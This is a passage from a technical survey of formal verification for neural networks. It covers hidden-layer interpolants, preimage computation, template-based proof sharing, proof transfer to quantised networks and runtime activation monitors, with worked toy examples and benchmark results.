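Property 1 gives a fairer comparison, since its two halves take a total of seven minutes even when run one after the other. Learning patterns for all the layers adds about four and a half minutes, and the failed attempts with looser patterns add an unreported amount of time.

Improvements in verifiers have since saved much more time than the split did. Properties 2 and 3 match the sixth and tenth properties of the standard ACAS Xu set, but Gopinath and colleagues don't name their network, so it may not be the one the standard set uses. Three tools in the 2026 competition solved every problem in that set within 116 seconds. Property 1 has the same input range as a standard property but a stronger postcondition, so the competition results don't include a time for it.

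### Working backwards from the output

A σ learned from data may or may not imply B. Another approach is to start from B and calculate which activation vectors lead to it. The set of all such vectors is called the preimage of B under the suffix. It is the weakest σ that implies B, and any subset of it also implies B, so only the first half of the proof remains.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes such parts for whole networks. The method needs only a bounded box of inputs and linear bounds on the output, so it could also run on a suffix. We can trace it on the layers of the toy network that come after the first, with N₁₁ and N₁₂ each between 0 and 2.

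The answer is class 1 when y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ is positive, so we need a lower bound on y₁. A ReLU never outputs less than its input, so N₂₁ is at least 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂. The input to N₂₂ is z = −0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂, which lies in [−1, 0.2]. By the straight-line bound from the background section, N₂₂ is at most (z + 1)/6. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives

y₁ ≥ 0.583·N₁₁ − 0.217·N₁₂ − 0.167.

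The answer is class 1 wherever the right-hand side is positive. This gives the condition N₁₂ < 2.69·N₁₁ − 0.77, which covers 84% of the true preimage within the box. It is also an interpolant for the square of inputs above, because all the activations in the triangle satisfy it.

The method covers more of the preimage by splitting the region and bounding each piece again. Splitting on the state of N₂₂ removes the need for the straight-line bound. Where N₂₂ is off, the condition becomes N₁₂ < 2.5·N₁₁, and where N₂₂ is on, no activation vector qualifies. Together the two pieces give the exact preimage. On larger networks, Zhang and colleagues use random samples to choose the splits that should add the most volume, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the samples. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid union of polyhedra.

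Dividing a region into smaller pieces can be harder at a hidden layer than at the input, because halving it along each of d dimensions creates 2ᵈ pieces. ACAS Xu, for example, has five inputs but 50 neurons in each layer. For images, the hidden layer can be easier, since a layer of 50 neurons has far fewer dimensions than an input of 784 pixels. Zhang and colleagues also note that an earlier method by Dathathri and colleagues (2019), based on symbolic interpolants, takes time exponential in the number of hidden neurons.

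Other researchers have tried to limit this growth. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks built on Bernstein polynomials, confines selected neurons to a narrow central interval, so that splitting p neurons at once creates at most 2p + 1 pieces instead of 3ᵖ. For ten neurons, that is at most 21 pieces instead of 59,049. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of decision trees to propose regions that satisfy the postcondition with high statistical confidence, but not certainty. A verifier would still have to check such a region before it could serve as σ in a proof.

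We can also approximate the preimage from outside. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes a region that contains every input leading to a given set of outputs. If we ran it on a suffix, with the outputs that violate B as the given set, every activation vector outside the region would satisfy B. The first half of the proof would then have to show that no input in A produces activations inside the region.

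### Reading a condition off a finished proof

A solver's proof can also supply an interpolant. Once we fix the states of the neurons, a network problem is a list of linear inequalities. If these inequalities have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add the results to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −2. Rümmer shows that adding only the multiplied inequalities from the first half of the problem gives an interpolant.

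In the toy network, the first half contains x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ −0.5. Suppose both first-layer neurons are on. Then 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂ equals 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, which is at least 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5. The second half assumes a counterexample, so y₁ ≤ 0. If N₂₂ is off, this requires 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂ ≤ 0. The two halves contradict each other, and the first half's share of the contradiction is

0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂ ≥ 0.5.

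The inequality no longer contains the inputs x₁ and x₂, only the shared activations. It also holds when N₁₂ is off, and it rules out N₂₂ being on, so it is an interpolant for the whole square.

We could also negate the second half's share, which gives 0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂ > 0. This is the weakest interpolant, N₁₂ < 2.5·N₁₁, rearranged. Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 works too, so one proof provides a range of conditions. In a larger proof, the condition grows with the number of cases. Rümmer's rules join the results with "or" when the solver splits on something in the first half, and with "and" when it splits on something in the second.

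Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, apply this to neural networks, but at the input rather than at a hidden layer. They start with one data point and use a solver to prove the network's classification of it, which is easy because every input value is fixed. From the proof they extract an interpolant, a condition that describes a region around the point where the network is guaranteed to give the same answer. One of their classifiers predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features, and another reads MNIST digits. The table shows how the choice of interpolation algorithm affected the result. A feature counts as relaxed if the condition no longer fixes it to its original value.

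| Algorithm | Heart: features relaxed | Heart: average number of inequalities | MNIST: features relaxed | MNIST: average number of inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0% | 20 | 0% | 927 |
| Strong | 97% | 51 | 100% | 209 |
| Middle | 100% | 51 | 100% | 209 |
| Weak | 100% | 51 | 100% | 209 |
| Weakest | 100% | 198 | 100% | 67,331 |

The strongest algorithm returns only the original point. The weakest covers the most space, but on MNIST it needs over 67,000 inequalities. The three in between produce far shorter conditions, and the weaker of these cover more space at the same length. All five algorithms took about the same time, around 0.04 seconds per point for the heart classifier and ten seconds for MNIST.

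Both classifiers have only one hidden layer. Labbaf and colleagues found that the time rose markedly from one hidden layer to four, probably because their solver is not optimised for neural networks. They leave hidden layers to future work. Since a suffix is itself a network, the same query could start from one activation vector and return a layer property around it.

An interpolant comes from a finished proof that A implies B, so it can't speed up that proof. The method helps when an easy proof, such as one about a single point, suggests a condition for a harder one, or when later questions can reuse the condition as a template.

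### Why leading verifiers do not split at a layer

Most leading verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases but doesn't split the proof at a layer. After each split on a neuron, the verifier bounds the whole network again, from input to output.

These tools compute conditions on hidden layers as they run. If a verifier proves a property by pushing boxes forward through the network, each box is an interpolant, because A implies it and it implies B. Rümmer calls a chain of such conditions a sequence interpolant. The verifier gets the whole chain from one pass, without learning a pattern or choosing a layer.

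Stopping completely at one layer would make the bounds looser. In the toy example, the box on the first layer shows that the input to N₂₁ is at least 0.4. α,β-CROWN instead carries linear bounds back to the inputs, so terms with x₁ and x₂ can partly cancel. For this square, that gives a lower bound of 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.05, which is at least 0.45, compared with the true minimum of 0.5. A box or an on/off pattern discards the relationships between neurons that make the better bound possible.

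A split also creates more to prove. A direct proof of property 1 has to show that "clear of conflict" beats four other advisories. The first half of the split proof has to establish the states of 48 neurons, and someone must first find a pattern for which both halves are true. For a single question, this can easily take more work than it saves.

INVPROP gives α,β-CROWN some of the benefit of a halfway condition without these drawbacks. Ordinary bound propagation uses only A to bound the hidden layers, while INVPROP also assumes that B is false, since the verifier is only looking for counterexamples. Suppose the bounds so far put N₂₁ between 0 and 1 and N₂₂ between 0 and 0.2. A counterexample to class 1 needs N₂₁ ≤ N₂₂, so the upper bound for N₂₁ drops from 1 to 0.2, which tightens the bounds on earlier layers. If the bounds ever contradict each other, no counterexample exists and the proof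 is complete.

Kotha and colleagues tested this on four networks that classify digits, with 50 pictures for each network. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, it raised the number from 48 to 54, out of the 116 problems that were not immediately easy. The time needed to tighten every layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth, so they applied it only to the last two hidden layers of the large network.

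## Reusing one proof for many questions

Splitting a proof at a hidden layer rarely saves time on a single question, but the second half, "σ implies B", does not depend on the input region A. Once a verifier has proved it, proving B for another region only requires showing that the region's activations satisfy σ. Some tasks require hundreds of proofs about one picture. For example, an attacker may be allowed to repaint any 2 by 2 square of pixels in an MNIST picture. The square has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, and for each one the verifier must prove that the label stays the same. Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, let these proofs share their second half and call the method proof sharing.

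### Templates

A template is a box T at layer k that a verifier has already proved to lead to B. For a new query, the verifier propagates the input region through the first k layers to get an abstract state Q. If Q lies inside T, which researchers call subsumption, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier continues through the remaining layers. The failed check adds a little time but never prevents a proof that the verifier would have found without templates.

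The method is sound because of a short theorem. Suppose that

- S(v) satisfies B for every activation vector v in T,
- Q contains P(x) for every input x in A, and
- Q lies inside T.

Then N(x) satisfies B for every x in A. This is the composition rule with T as the halfway condition, since P(x) is in T by the last two lines.

In the toy network, the box with N₁₁ in [1, 2] and N₁₂ in [0, 0.5] came from the square with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, −0.5]. This box has already been proved to lead to class 1, so it can serve as a template.

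A new query has x₁ in [0.2, 0.4] and x₂ in [−1.4, −0.9]. Then x₁ − x₂ lies in [1.1, 1.8] and x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1.2, −0.5], so N₁₁ is in [1.1, 1.8] and N₁₂ is 0. Four comparisons confirm that these values fit inside the template, so the answer is class 1. The two input regions share no points because their x₁ ranges are disjoint, so comparing the input regions would not have revealed that one proof covers both.

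A third query, with x₁ in [0.1, 0.3] and x₂ in [−0.7, −0.5], gives N₁₁ in [0.6, 1] and falls outside the template, although its answer is also class 1. A larger template, the box with N₁₁ in [0.5, 2.5] and N₁₂ in [0, 0.75], would have covered it. This box also leads to class 1, because it keeps the input to N₂₁ at 0.1 or more and N₂₂ off.

### Building a large template

Fischer and colleagues build new templates for each picture, in four steps:

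1. Use binary search to find the largest ball around the picture for which the verifier can prove B.
2. Push the ball to layer k and draw the smallest box around the resulting abstract state.
3. Check whether the verifier can prove B for the whole box.
4. Rescale the box around its centre, and use binary search to find the largest version that passes the check.

The third step can fail because a box loses information about how neurons vary together, which the verifier, DeepZ, records using shapes called zonotopes. For example, in the toy network, every input in the ball of radius 0.25 around (1, 0) gives class 1, because the input to N₂₁, 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, is at least 0.05 and N₂₂ is off. But the smallest box that contains the ball's first-layer values has both neurons in [0.5, 1.5]. It includes N₁₁ = 0.5 and N₁₂ = 1.5, which no input in the ball produces and which lead to a tie. Shrinking the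 box to 80% of its width puts both neurons in [0.6, 1.4], and the input to N₂₁ is then at least 0.02. The verifier can prove that this smaller box gives class 1, but the box no longer contains all the first-layer values that the ball produces.

Binary search assumes that shrinking a provable region keeps it provable. This is not always true for DeepZ, so the search may miss the largest template. The template it returns is still valid, because the verifier has proved it.

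A proof for a ball can help with patches even though neither region contains the other. A patch can turn four pixels from black to white, while a ball changes every pixel slightly. In a fully connected network, each neuron combines all the pixels, and after a layer or two the patch often moves every neuron by less than the ball does. Fischer and colleagues expect less sharing in convolutional networks, where each neuron receives only a few neighbouring values. A patch then strongly affects a few neurons until a later layer pools them, and by then there is little work left to skip.

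### Results for patches and rotations

Fischer and colleagues tested 2 by 2 patches on 100 pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. CIFAR-10 pictures are slightly larger, so the patch has 961 possible positions. The table shows the share of positions that matched a single template, by the template's layer.

| Data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Positions DeepZ can prove |
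|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.6% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 33.7% | 34.4% | 42.2% |

The last column explains much of the gap between the two data sets. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ fails to prove 58% of the positions even when it analyses the whole network, and a template can hardly save time on those. A layer-3 template covers about 80% of the positions that DeepZ can prove.

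With templates at layers 2 and 3, the average verification time per image fell from 2.10 to 1.10 seconds on MNIST and from 3.28 to 2.45 seconds on CIFAR-10, including the time to build the templates. For larger networks, with nine layers of 500 neurons, the speedups were 2.0-fold on MNIST and 1.2-fold on CIFAR-10.

Using four templates per layer, one for each quarter of the picture, raised the MNIST match rate from 94.1% to 95.0%, but it also raised the time per picture to 3.49 seconds, longer than with no templates.

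The second test allowed MNIST pictures to rotate by up to 2 degrees and change slightly in contrast and brightness. DeepZ is too imprecise to handle the whole range at once, so the method splits the range into pieces and proves each one. Das and colleagues repeated this set-up and give the number of queries per picture.

| Parts per range | Queries per picture | Pictures proved | Seconds without templates | Seconds with one template |
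|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 73% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 216 | 91% | 9.29 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 512 | 93% | 20.64 | 7.48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95% | 38.50 | 13.38 |

The speedup from templates grows from 1.6-fold to 2.9-fold as the parts get smaller. Using more parts also makes it possible to verify more pictures, and eight parts with a template take less time than six without one.

For rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, extra templates did help. One template matched 38.0% of the 200 pieces and cut the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds, while three templates matched 58.5% and cut it to 8.34 seconds. All patch queries include the original picture, so a template around that picture is close to all of them, whereas a digit turned 40 degrees to the left has little in common with one turned 40 degrees to the right.

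### How much time a template can save

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speed-up S, the time without templates divided by the time with them. It uses these quantities:

- L is the number of layers, and k is the layer where the templates are.
- r is the number of queries, and m is the number of templates.
- ρ is the share of queries that match at least one template.
- ν is the time to analyse one layer for one query.
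- λ is the cost of building one template, as a multiple of one complete analysis of the network.
- η is the time to compare one query with one template.

Without templates, the verifier spends Lν on each query, or rLν in total. With templates, it spends λmLν on building them. It then spends kν on each query's prefix, ηm on comparisons and, for the share 1 − ρ that match nothing, (L − k)ν on the suffix. Dividing the first total by the second gives

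S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

The last term is the saving, and the two before it are the overhead. Running more queries reduces the overhead per query of building templates, but every query still needs its own comparisons.

For MNIST patches at layer 2, ρ is 0.856, k is 2 and L is 7. The saving is 0.856 × 5/7 = 0.61, so even with no overhead S is at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If every query matched, the limit would be 3.5.

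The measured speed-up for a layer-2 template was 1.83, lower than the formula predicts. The difference comes partly from overhead and partly from the formula's assumption that all layers take equally long. By Fischer and colleagues' measurements, a perfect match rate with no overhead would give a speed-up of 2.90 rather than 3.5. The first two layers must therefore take 34% of the time instead of 2/7, or 29%, probably because the first one has to process 784 pixels. As a result, the formula somewhat overestimates the speed-up from templates at early layers.

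### Why some networks resist templates

Whether templates match depends heavily on the network, and Das and colleagues attribute much of the variation to undecided neurons, whose intervals cross zero. For every neuron, a template's interval is at least as wide as that of any query it contains, so a neuron that is undecided in the query is also undecided in the template.

This is harmless if the queries all leave the same neurons undecided. For example, if a layer has 200 neurons and each of 20 queries leaves the same ten undecided, one template with ten undecided neurons can cover all the queries. But if no two queries share an undecided neuron, the template leaves all 200 undecided, and the verifier's bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything about it.

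To measure this, Das and colleagues count jointly stable neurons, where "stable" means not undecided. For a threshold p, the measure is the percentage of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. At p = 1, it counts only neurons that are stable in every query. In the example above, that gives 95% when the same neurons are undecided in every query and 0% when the undecided neurons differ between queries. If the measure drops steeply as p rises, the undecided neurons vary between queries, and a template can cover more queries only by becoming much less precise.

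In most of the 12 networks studied, the measure dropped quickly at the first layer and more slowly at later ones, and match rates were higher where it stayed high. The main exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks with standard or adversarial training, whose early layers had many jointly stable neurons but few matches. This is possible because a neuron can be on in both of two queries while its value is between 1 and 2 in one and between 5 and 6 in the other. A low value of the measure is therefore good evidence that templates will fail, but a high value doesn't guarantee that they will work.

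The training method also had a large effect on match rates. Certified training, which pushes a network towards tight provable bounds, generally gave higher rates than standard training or adversarial training, which adds pictures produced by gradient attacks. The difference was mostly in the early layers on MNIST and in all layers on CIFAR-10. Rates also varied between certified methods, with one reaching about 80% at layer 2 on MNIST and another staying below 60%.

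### Testing templates on 750,000 queries

Das and colleagues then tried a much harder task, in which an attacker may change any three pixels to any values. An MNIST picture has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one. Two existing tools, Calzone and CoverD, need fewer checks because they check larger sets. If no change to 100 particular pixels can alter the label, neither can a change to any of the 161,700 triples among them. The tools choose their sets so that every triple lies in at least one, and they split any set whose proof fails.

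The experiment used up to 75,000 queries for each of ten pictures, or 750,000 per network. It covered 48 configurations, combining six networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two query tools and two kinds of abstract state (boxes and DeepZ's zonotopes). Each query took about seven milliseconds without templates, so even a small overhead matters.

Earlier work used a fixed policy of one template at each of layers 2 and 3. Its results ranged from a 1.91-fold speedup to a 14% slowdown, and it was slower than using no templates in 19 of the 48 configurations. Almost all of these 19 involved networks where fewer than 7% of queries matched.

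Their own tool, FastCert, decides for each picture whether and where to use templates. It builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer, tests them on 200 sample queries, and keeps a layer only if the match rate is at least

(λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

This is the rate at which the cost formula gives S = 1. In a seven-layer network, the last factor is 1.4 at layer 2 and 7 at layer 6, so the same overhead requires a match rate five times as high at layer 6 as at layer 2. If no layer qualifies, FastCert verifies the picture without templates.

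The table shows six of the 48 configurations, all with zonotopes and Calzone's queries. Speeds are relative to using no templates.

| Network | Fixed: match rate | Fixed: speed | FastCert: match rate | FastCert: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified against patches (large) | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, standard training | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
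| CIFAR-10, certified against patches (large) | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, certified for several kinds of change | 3.5% | 0.94 | 31.5% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

The third row shows why the choice of layer matters. Layers 2 and 3 were useless for that network, but FastCert found layers where 88.7% of queries matched. These were probably late layers, because so many matches raised the speed by only 17%. In the last row nothing worked, but FastCert lost only 1% of the speed to its sampling, instead of 10% to useless comparisons.

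FastCert beat the fixed policy in 46 of the 48 configurations and was 1.13 times as fast on average. (Das and colleagues give 1.3 in the abstract on their web page, but 1.13 is the average of the results in the paper's tables.) In the same tables, FastCert was on average 1.24 times as fast as using no templates, and the fixed policy was 1.09 times as fast. The typical benefit of using templates is therefore modest, with large gains on a few networks that suit the method.

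FastCert could probably make better choices. It tests every layer on the full sample, although a later layer receives only the queries that earlier templates missed. It also picks the number of templates that gives the highest match rate, which may not be the fastest. And each picture needs its own set of templates.

### Reusing conflicts instead of regions

Complete verifiers can reuse a different part of a proof. When branch-and-bound closes a branch, the verifier has shown that no input in A both satisfies that branch's activation pattern, meaning the neuron states fixed along it, and violates B. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store these patterns as "conflicts". On a later query, a SAT solver compares the states fixed so far with the stored conflicts and can then close a branch immediately or work out the state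 of another neuron.

A conflict depends on A, so it remains valid only if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new query checks for the same violations or fewer. The second toy query above could not reuse a conflict from the first, because their inputs don't overlap. In a search for the largest safe radius around a picture, conflicts found at radius 0.1 apply at 0.05 but not at 0.2. Unlike templates, which require a finished proof, conflicts are useful even when the earlier query timed out or found a counterexample.

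Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou and searched for the safe radius of 1,000 MNIST pictures. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of pictures solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The gain was larger, 1.9-fold, on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, where Marabou halves a region whenever it runs out of time and reuses that region's conflicts in both halves. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels that determines the label of a traffic sign, only 70 of 1,000 pictures produced conflicts to reuse. For those, the average set shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels.

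### What survives a change to the network

Developers often change a network after verifying it. A template's proof depends only on the suffix, so it remains valid after any change to the prefix. If the suffix changes, the verifier has to prove the template again.

The variant of the toy network used earlier for decision trees has the same later layers but a different first layer, with N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and N₁₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The box with N₁₁ in [1, 2] and N₁₂ in [0, 0.5] still leads to class 1, without a new proof. But the square of inputs that produced the box now gives N₁₁ between 0 and 0.5, which is outside the box. A change to the prefix preserves "T implies B" but not "A implies T", so "A implies T" must be checked again on the new prefix for every query.

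Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to make a network smaller and faster, usually changes every layer. Suppose we round the original toy network's weights to multiples of 0.25. The first layer stays the same, but in the second layer 0.2 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0. Over the template, the input to N₂₁ is now at least 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, and N₂₂ is still off. This one new check shows that the template is valid for the rounded network, so the template can again be used for many queries.

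Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, developed this into a tool called FANC. It first builds templates on the original network. For each changed version, it runs the original picture through both networks and compares the activations at layer k. It widens the template in the dimensions where the activations differ most, because the new network's abstract states are likely to extend beyond the template there. It then checks the adjusted template on the new suffix, so a poor adjustment can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

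The method requires the two networks to have the same architecture and to behave similarly. Ugare and colleagues measure similarity by the relative difference between the two activation vectors,

‖P(x) − P′(x)‖ / ‖P(x)‖,

where P′ is the changed prefix. They take the largest value over all layers and a set of test pictures. This number helps predict whether templates will match, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

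FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, with a median speedup of 1.55 times, on networks quantised in three ways and tested against five kinds of attack. On pruned networks, with 10% to 90% of their weights removed, it was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median speedup of 1.48 times. DeepZ ran without templates, so these speedups include the benefit of sharing a template among many queries on one network. The comparison doesn't measure how much time FANC saves by transferring templates instead of building new ones.

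Conflicts are harder to transfer because changing the weights can turn an impossible combination of neuron states into a possible one. *MUC-G4* (2025) addresses this for quantised and pruned networks by using minimal sets of contradictory constraints from the original proof to guide the solver.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses a whole chain of boxes, one for each layer. In the original proof, every layer maps its box into the next one, and the last box satisfies B. The paper considers two changes that are common in automated driving, where engineers find new situations on the road and retrain the network to handle them.

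The first is a larger input region. If all the new inputs stay inside the old box at layer 2, the rest of the proof remains valid. Ordinary bound propagation often cannot show this, since a larger input region usually gives larger boxes. In Cheng and Yan's example, the old box limits a neuron to 12. Raising the upper limit of both inputs from 1 to 1.1 raises the computed bound to 12.4, which is above that limit. But an exact solver finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof covers the new inputs. Exact solving is feasible here because the solver analyses only two layers.

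The second change is fine-tuning, which slightly adjusts the weights. For each layer, the verifier checks whether the new weights still map that layer's old box into the next layer's old box. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the verifier enlarges the box that was too small and propagates it through the later layers until the result fits inside an old box. If it never fits, the verifier has to start over.

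The single-layer check works only if the old boxes are somewhat larger than they need to be. Interval arithmetic is exact for a single layer, so if each box is as small as the previous one allows, a slight increase in one weight can push a value outside the next box. Cheng and Yan therefore also allow checks that span several layers, where the old bounds are usually looser than the true range. These checks are harder but more likely to succeed.

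They tested both kinds of reuse on a one-tenth-scale model car, whose network turns a camera picture into a point to steer towards. Over four rounds of changes, re-verifying a larger input region took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. Re-verifying the network after fine-tuning took 4.19% to 8.52% in three rounds and 37.52% in the other, where the original proof had been quick. The fine-tuning figures count only the slower of two parallel checks, so the total computing time could be up to twice as high.

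The car's convolutional layers were too large for the verifier, so Cheng and Yan left them out of the proof and kept their weights fixed during fine-tuning. The proof's input region was a box around the activations those layers produced on recorded pictures, plus a margin. Whenever a new picture on the track produced activations outside the box, the old proof did not apply to it, and they had to enlarge the box and verify again.

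## Properties checked while the network runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each picture from the model car's camera as it arrives, to see whether it produces activations inside the box. Nobody can check this in advance for every picture the camera might take. Cheng and colleagues included a runtime monitor in their proof about the Audi driving network.

### Proving only the last layers

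The Audi network turns a camera picture into the car's next waypoint and orientation. A natural requirement is that its output never direct the car far to the left when the road bends right. "Far to the left" is easy to write as linear inequalities on the outputs, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels.

Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier, h, to recognise when the road bends right. People label the training pictures, and h learns to predict the label from the driving network's activations at a late layer. For an activation vector v, h(v) = 1 means that h predicts a right bend. The suffix S, which consists of the network's remaining layers, also takes v as input, so a solver can search for a v with h(v) = 1 and an unsafe output S(v) without analysing the earlier layers.

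Two lemmas justify this search. Both assume that h is right about every possible picture.

- Lemma 1: if no activation vector v has both h(v) = 1 and an unsafe S(v), the network is safe on every picture of a right bend.
- Lemma 2: let R be a region that contains P(x) for every input x. If no v in R has both h(v) = 1 and an unsafe S(v), the network is safe on every picture of a right bend.

Lemma 1 requires no assumption about the prefix, because every picture produces some activation vector and the search covers all vectors. However, a vector that no picture can produce may make the proof fail. Lemma 2 excludes many such vectors but assumes that R contains everything the prefix can produce. Bound propagation through the prefix can prove this assumption, but R may still be too large, because it also contains the vectors that meaningless pictures produce.

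Cheng and colleagues therefore fit a smaller region around the activations of the training pictures. They assume that a new picture's activations will also fall inside this region. This isn't guaranteed, so the runtime monitor warns whenever they fall outside it.

The toy network with the seven-row table of activations shows the difference. Let an output be unsafe when y₁ ≤ 0, and let h(v) = 1 when N₁₁ is at least 0.5. Under Lemma 1, the solver finds the vector (1, 10), which gives the unsafe output y₁ = −0.5. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each first-layer neuron lies between 0 and 2. Under Lemma 2, this box excludes (1, 10) but still contains (0.5, 2), which gives y₁ = 0, also unsafe. The three class 1 inputs in the table have N₁₁ between 1 and 2 and N₁₂ between 0 and 1. In that smaller box, the input to N₂₁ is at least 0.3 and N₂₂ is off, so the proof succeeds.

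At run time, the input (1, 0.5) produces (0.5, 1.5), which lies outside the box and leads to a tie, so the monitor correctly warns. It also warns about (0.4, −0.5), which produces (0.9, 0), although the network correctly chooses class 1. A warning means only that the proof does not apply to this input.

### What the Audi proof established

The training pictures were taken on one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that, as long as the monitor raises no warning, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road.

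They suspect that the network itself is at fault, which may be true, but a proof can also fail for other reasons. The region may contain vectors that no picture produces, or h may accept some straight roads. The requirement also leaves little margin, because the right waypoint for a gentle bend is almost straight ahead.

Cheng and colleagues could not pose the verification question for some concepts. For example, the late layers seem to lack information about traffic in adjacent lanes, so the solver has no usable input condition for it. They suggest looking for counterexamples instead, by collecting more pictures or attacking the network.

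The car could get much of the same protection without a proof. It computes both h(v) and the output for every picture, so it could reject any "far left" suggestion on a right bend. With the proof, engineers know before anyone drives the car that this conflict never occurs inside the region. Cheng and colleagues also argue that the region check is useful even without a proof, because unusual activations can reveal a gap in the training data or conditions nobody designed the system for.

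### When the concept classifier is wrong

In practice h makes mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues divide all pictures into four groups and give each a probability.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h(v) = 1 | α | β |
| h(v) = 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The pictures in group β make the solver check more than it needs to, which can cause a proof to fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The pictures in group γ show right bends that the proof leaves out, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ.

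The claim requires the network to give a safe output on every training picture of a right bend that h misses. Developers can check this by running the network on those pictures. The claim also depends on activations staying inside the monitored region, and a later section covers bounds on how often they leave it. Finally, someone has to estimate γ on new labelled pictures, because h will usually make fewer mistakes on the pictures it was trained on.

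Even when all this holds, 1 − γ can be misleading, because γ is a share of all pictures, not of right bends. Suppose 5% of pictures show a right bend and h misses a fifth of them. Then γ is 1% and the claim holds with 99% probability, yet the proof leaves out a fifth of right bends. A classifier that always outputs "no" would have a γ of 5%, so it would support a 95% claim even though the proof would cover no pictures. The ratio α/(α + γ) is more informative, since it is 80% for the first classifier and zero for the second.

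### Rules for human-readable concepts

A decision tree can replace the small classifier. Gopinath and colleagues use Prophecy to learn rules for concepts such as "there is a shadow on the runway", the same way it learns rules for the network's answer. Each rule limits the values of a few neurons in one layer, so a solver can use it directly as an input condition.

The early experiments used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera picture. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint the results in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. In the table, precision is the share of test pictures matching the rule that show the concept, and recall is the share of pictures showing the concept that match the rule.

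| Concept | Neuron conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |

All four rules were perfectly precise on the pictures used to learn them. The whole data set had only 450 pictures, so this was weak evidence.

Which figure matters depends on the use. In a proof, low recall is the problem, because the pictures a rule misses make up the γ group, while a false match only gives the solver more to check. A monitor that used the "absent" rule to reject pictures without a centre line would let 88% of them through. Accepting only pictures that match the "present" rule works much better, although about 7% of the accepted pictures would still lack a centre line if the test pictures are typical.

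Formica and colleagues could not rerun the TaxiNet experiment because Boeing owns the data, so they tested the method on handwritten digits and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99% on both, and average recall was 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma. The concepts in these tests are easier to detect than a shadow because they are the network's own classes or groups of them. For lymphoma, the researchers also kept only image patches that a network had classified with a score above 95%. High precision there shows that activations in late layers predict the network's answer, which is less surprising than predicting a concept the network was not trained to report.

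Recall is low partly because each figure describes a single rule. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) accept a picture if it matches any of a concept's ten best rules. Two rules from the same tree never match the same picture, so their recalls add up. On test data, recall rose by about 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. A proof about the combined condition would need a separate check for each of the ten rules.

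### Warnings about unfamiliar activations

A monitor can also work without a postcondition. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes one that stores the on/off neuron patterns that the training data produces in the trained network. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor looks for a stored pattern that differs from the input's pattern in at most a chosen number of neurons. If it finds none, it warns that the decision has no support in the training data. Allowing more differences reduces false alarms but lets more unusual inputs pass without a warning.

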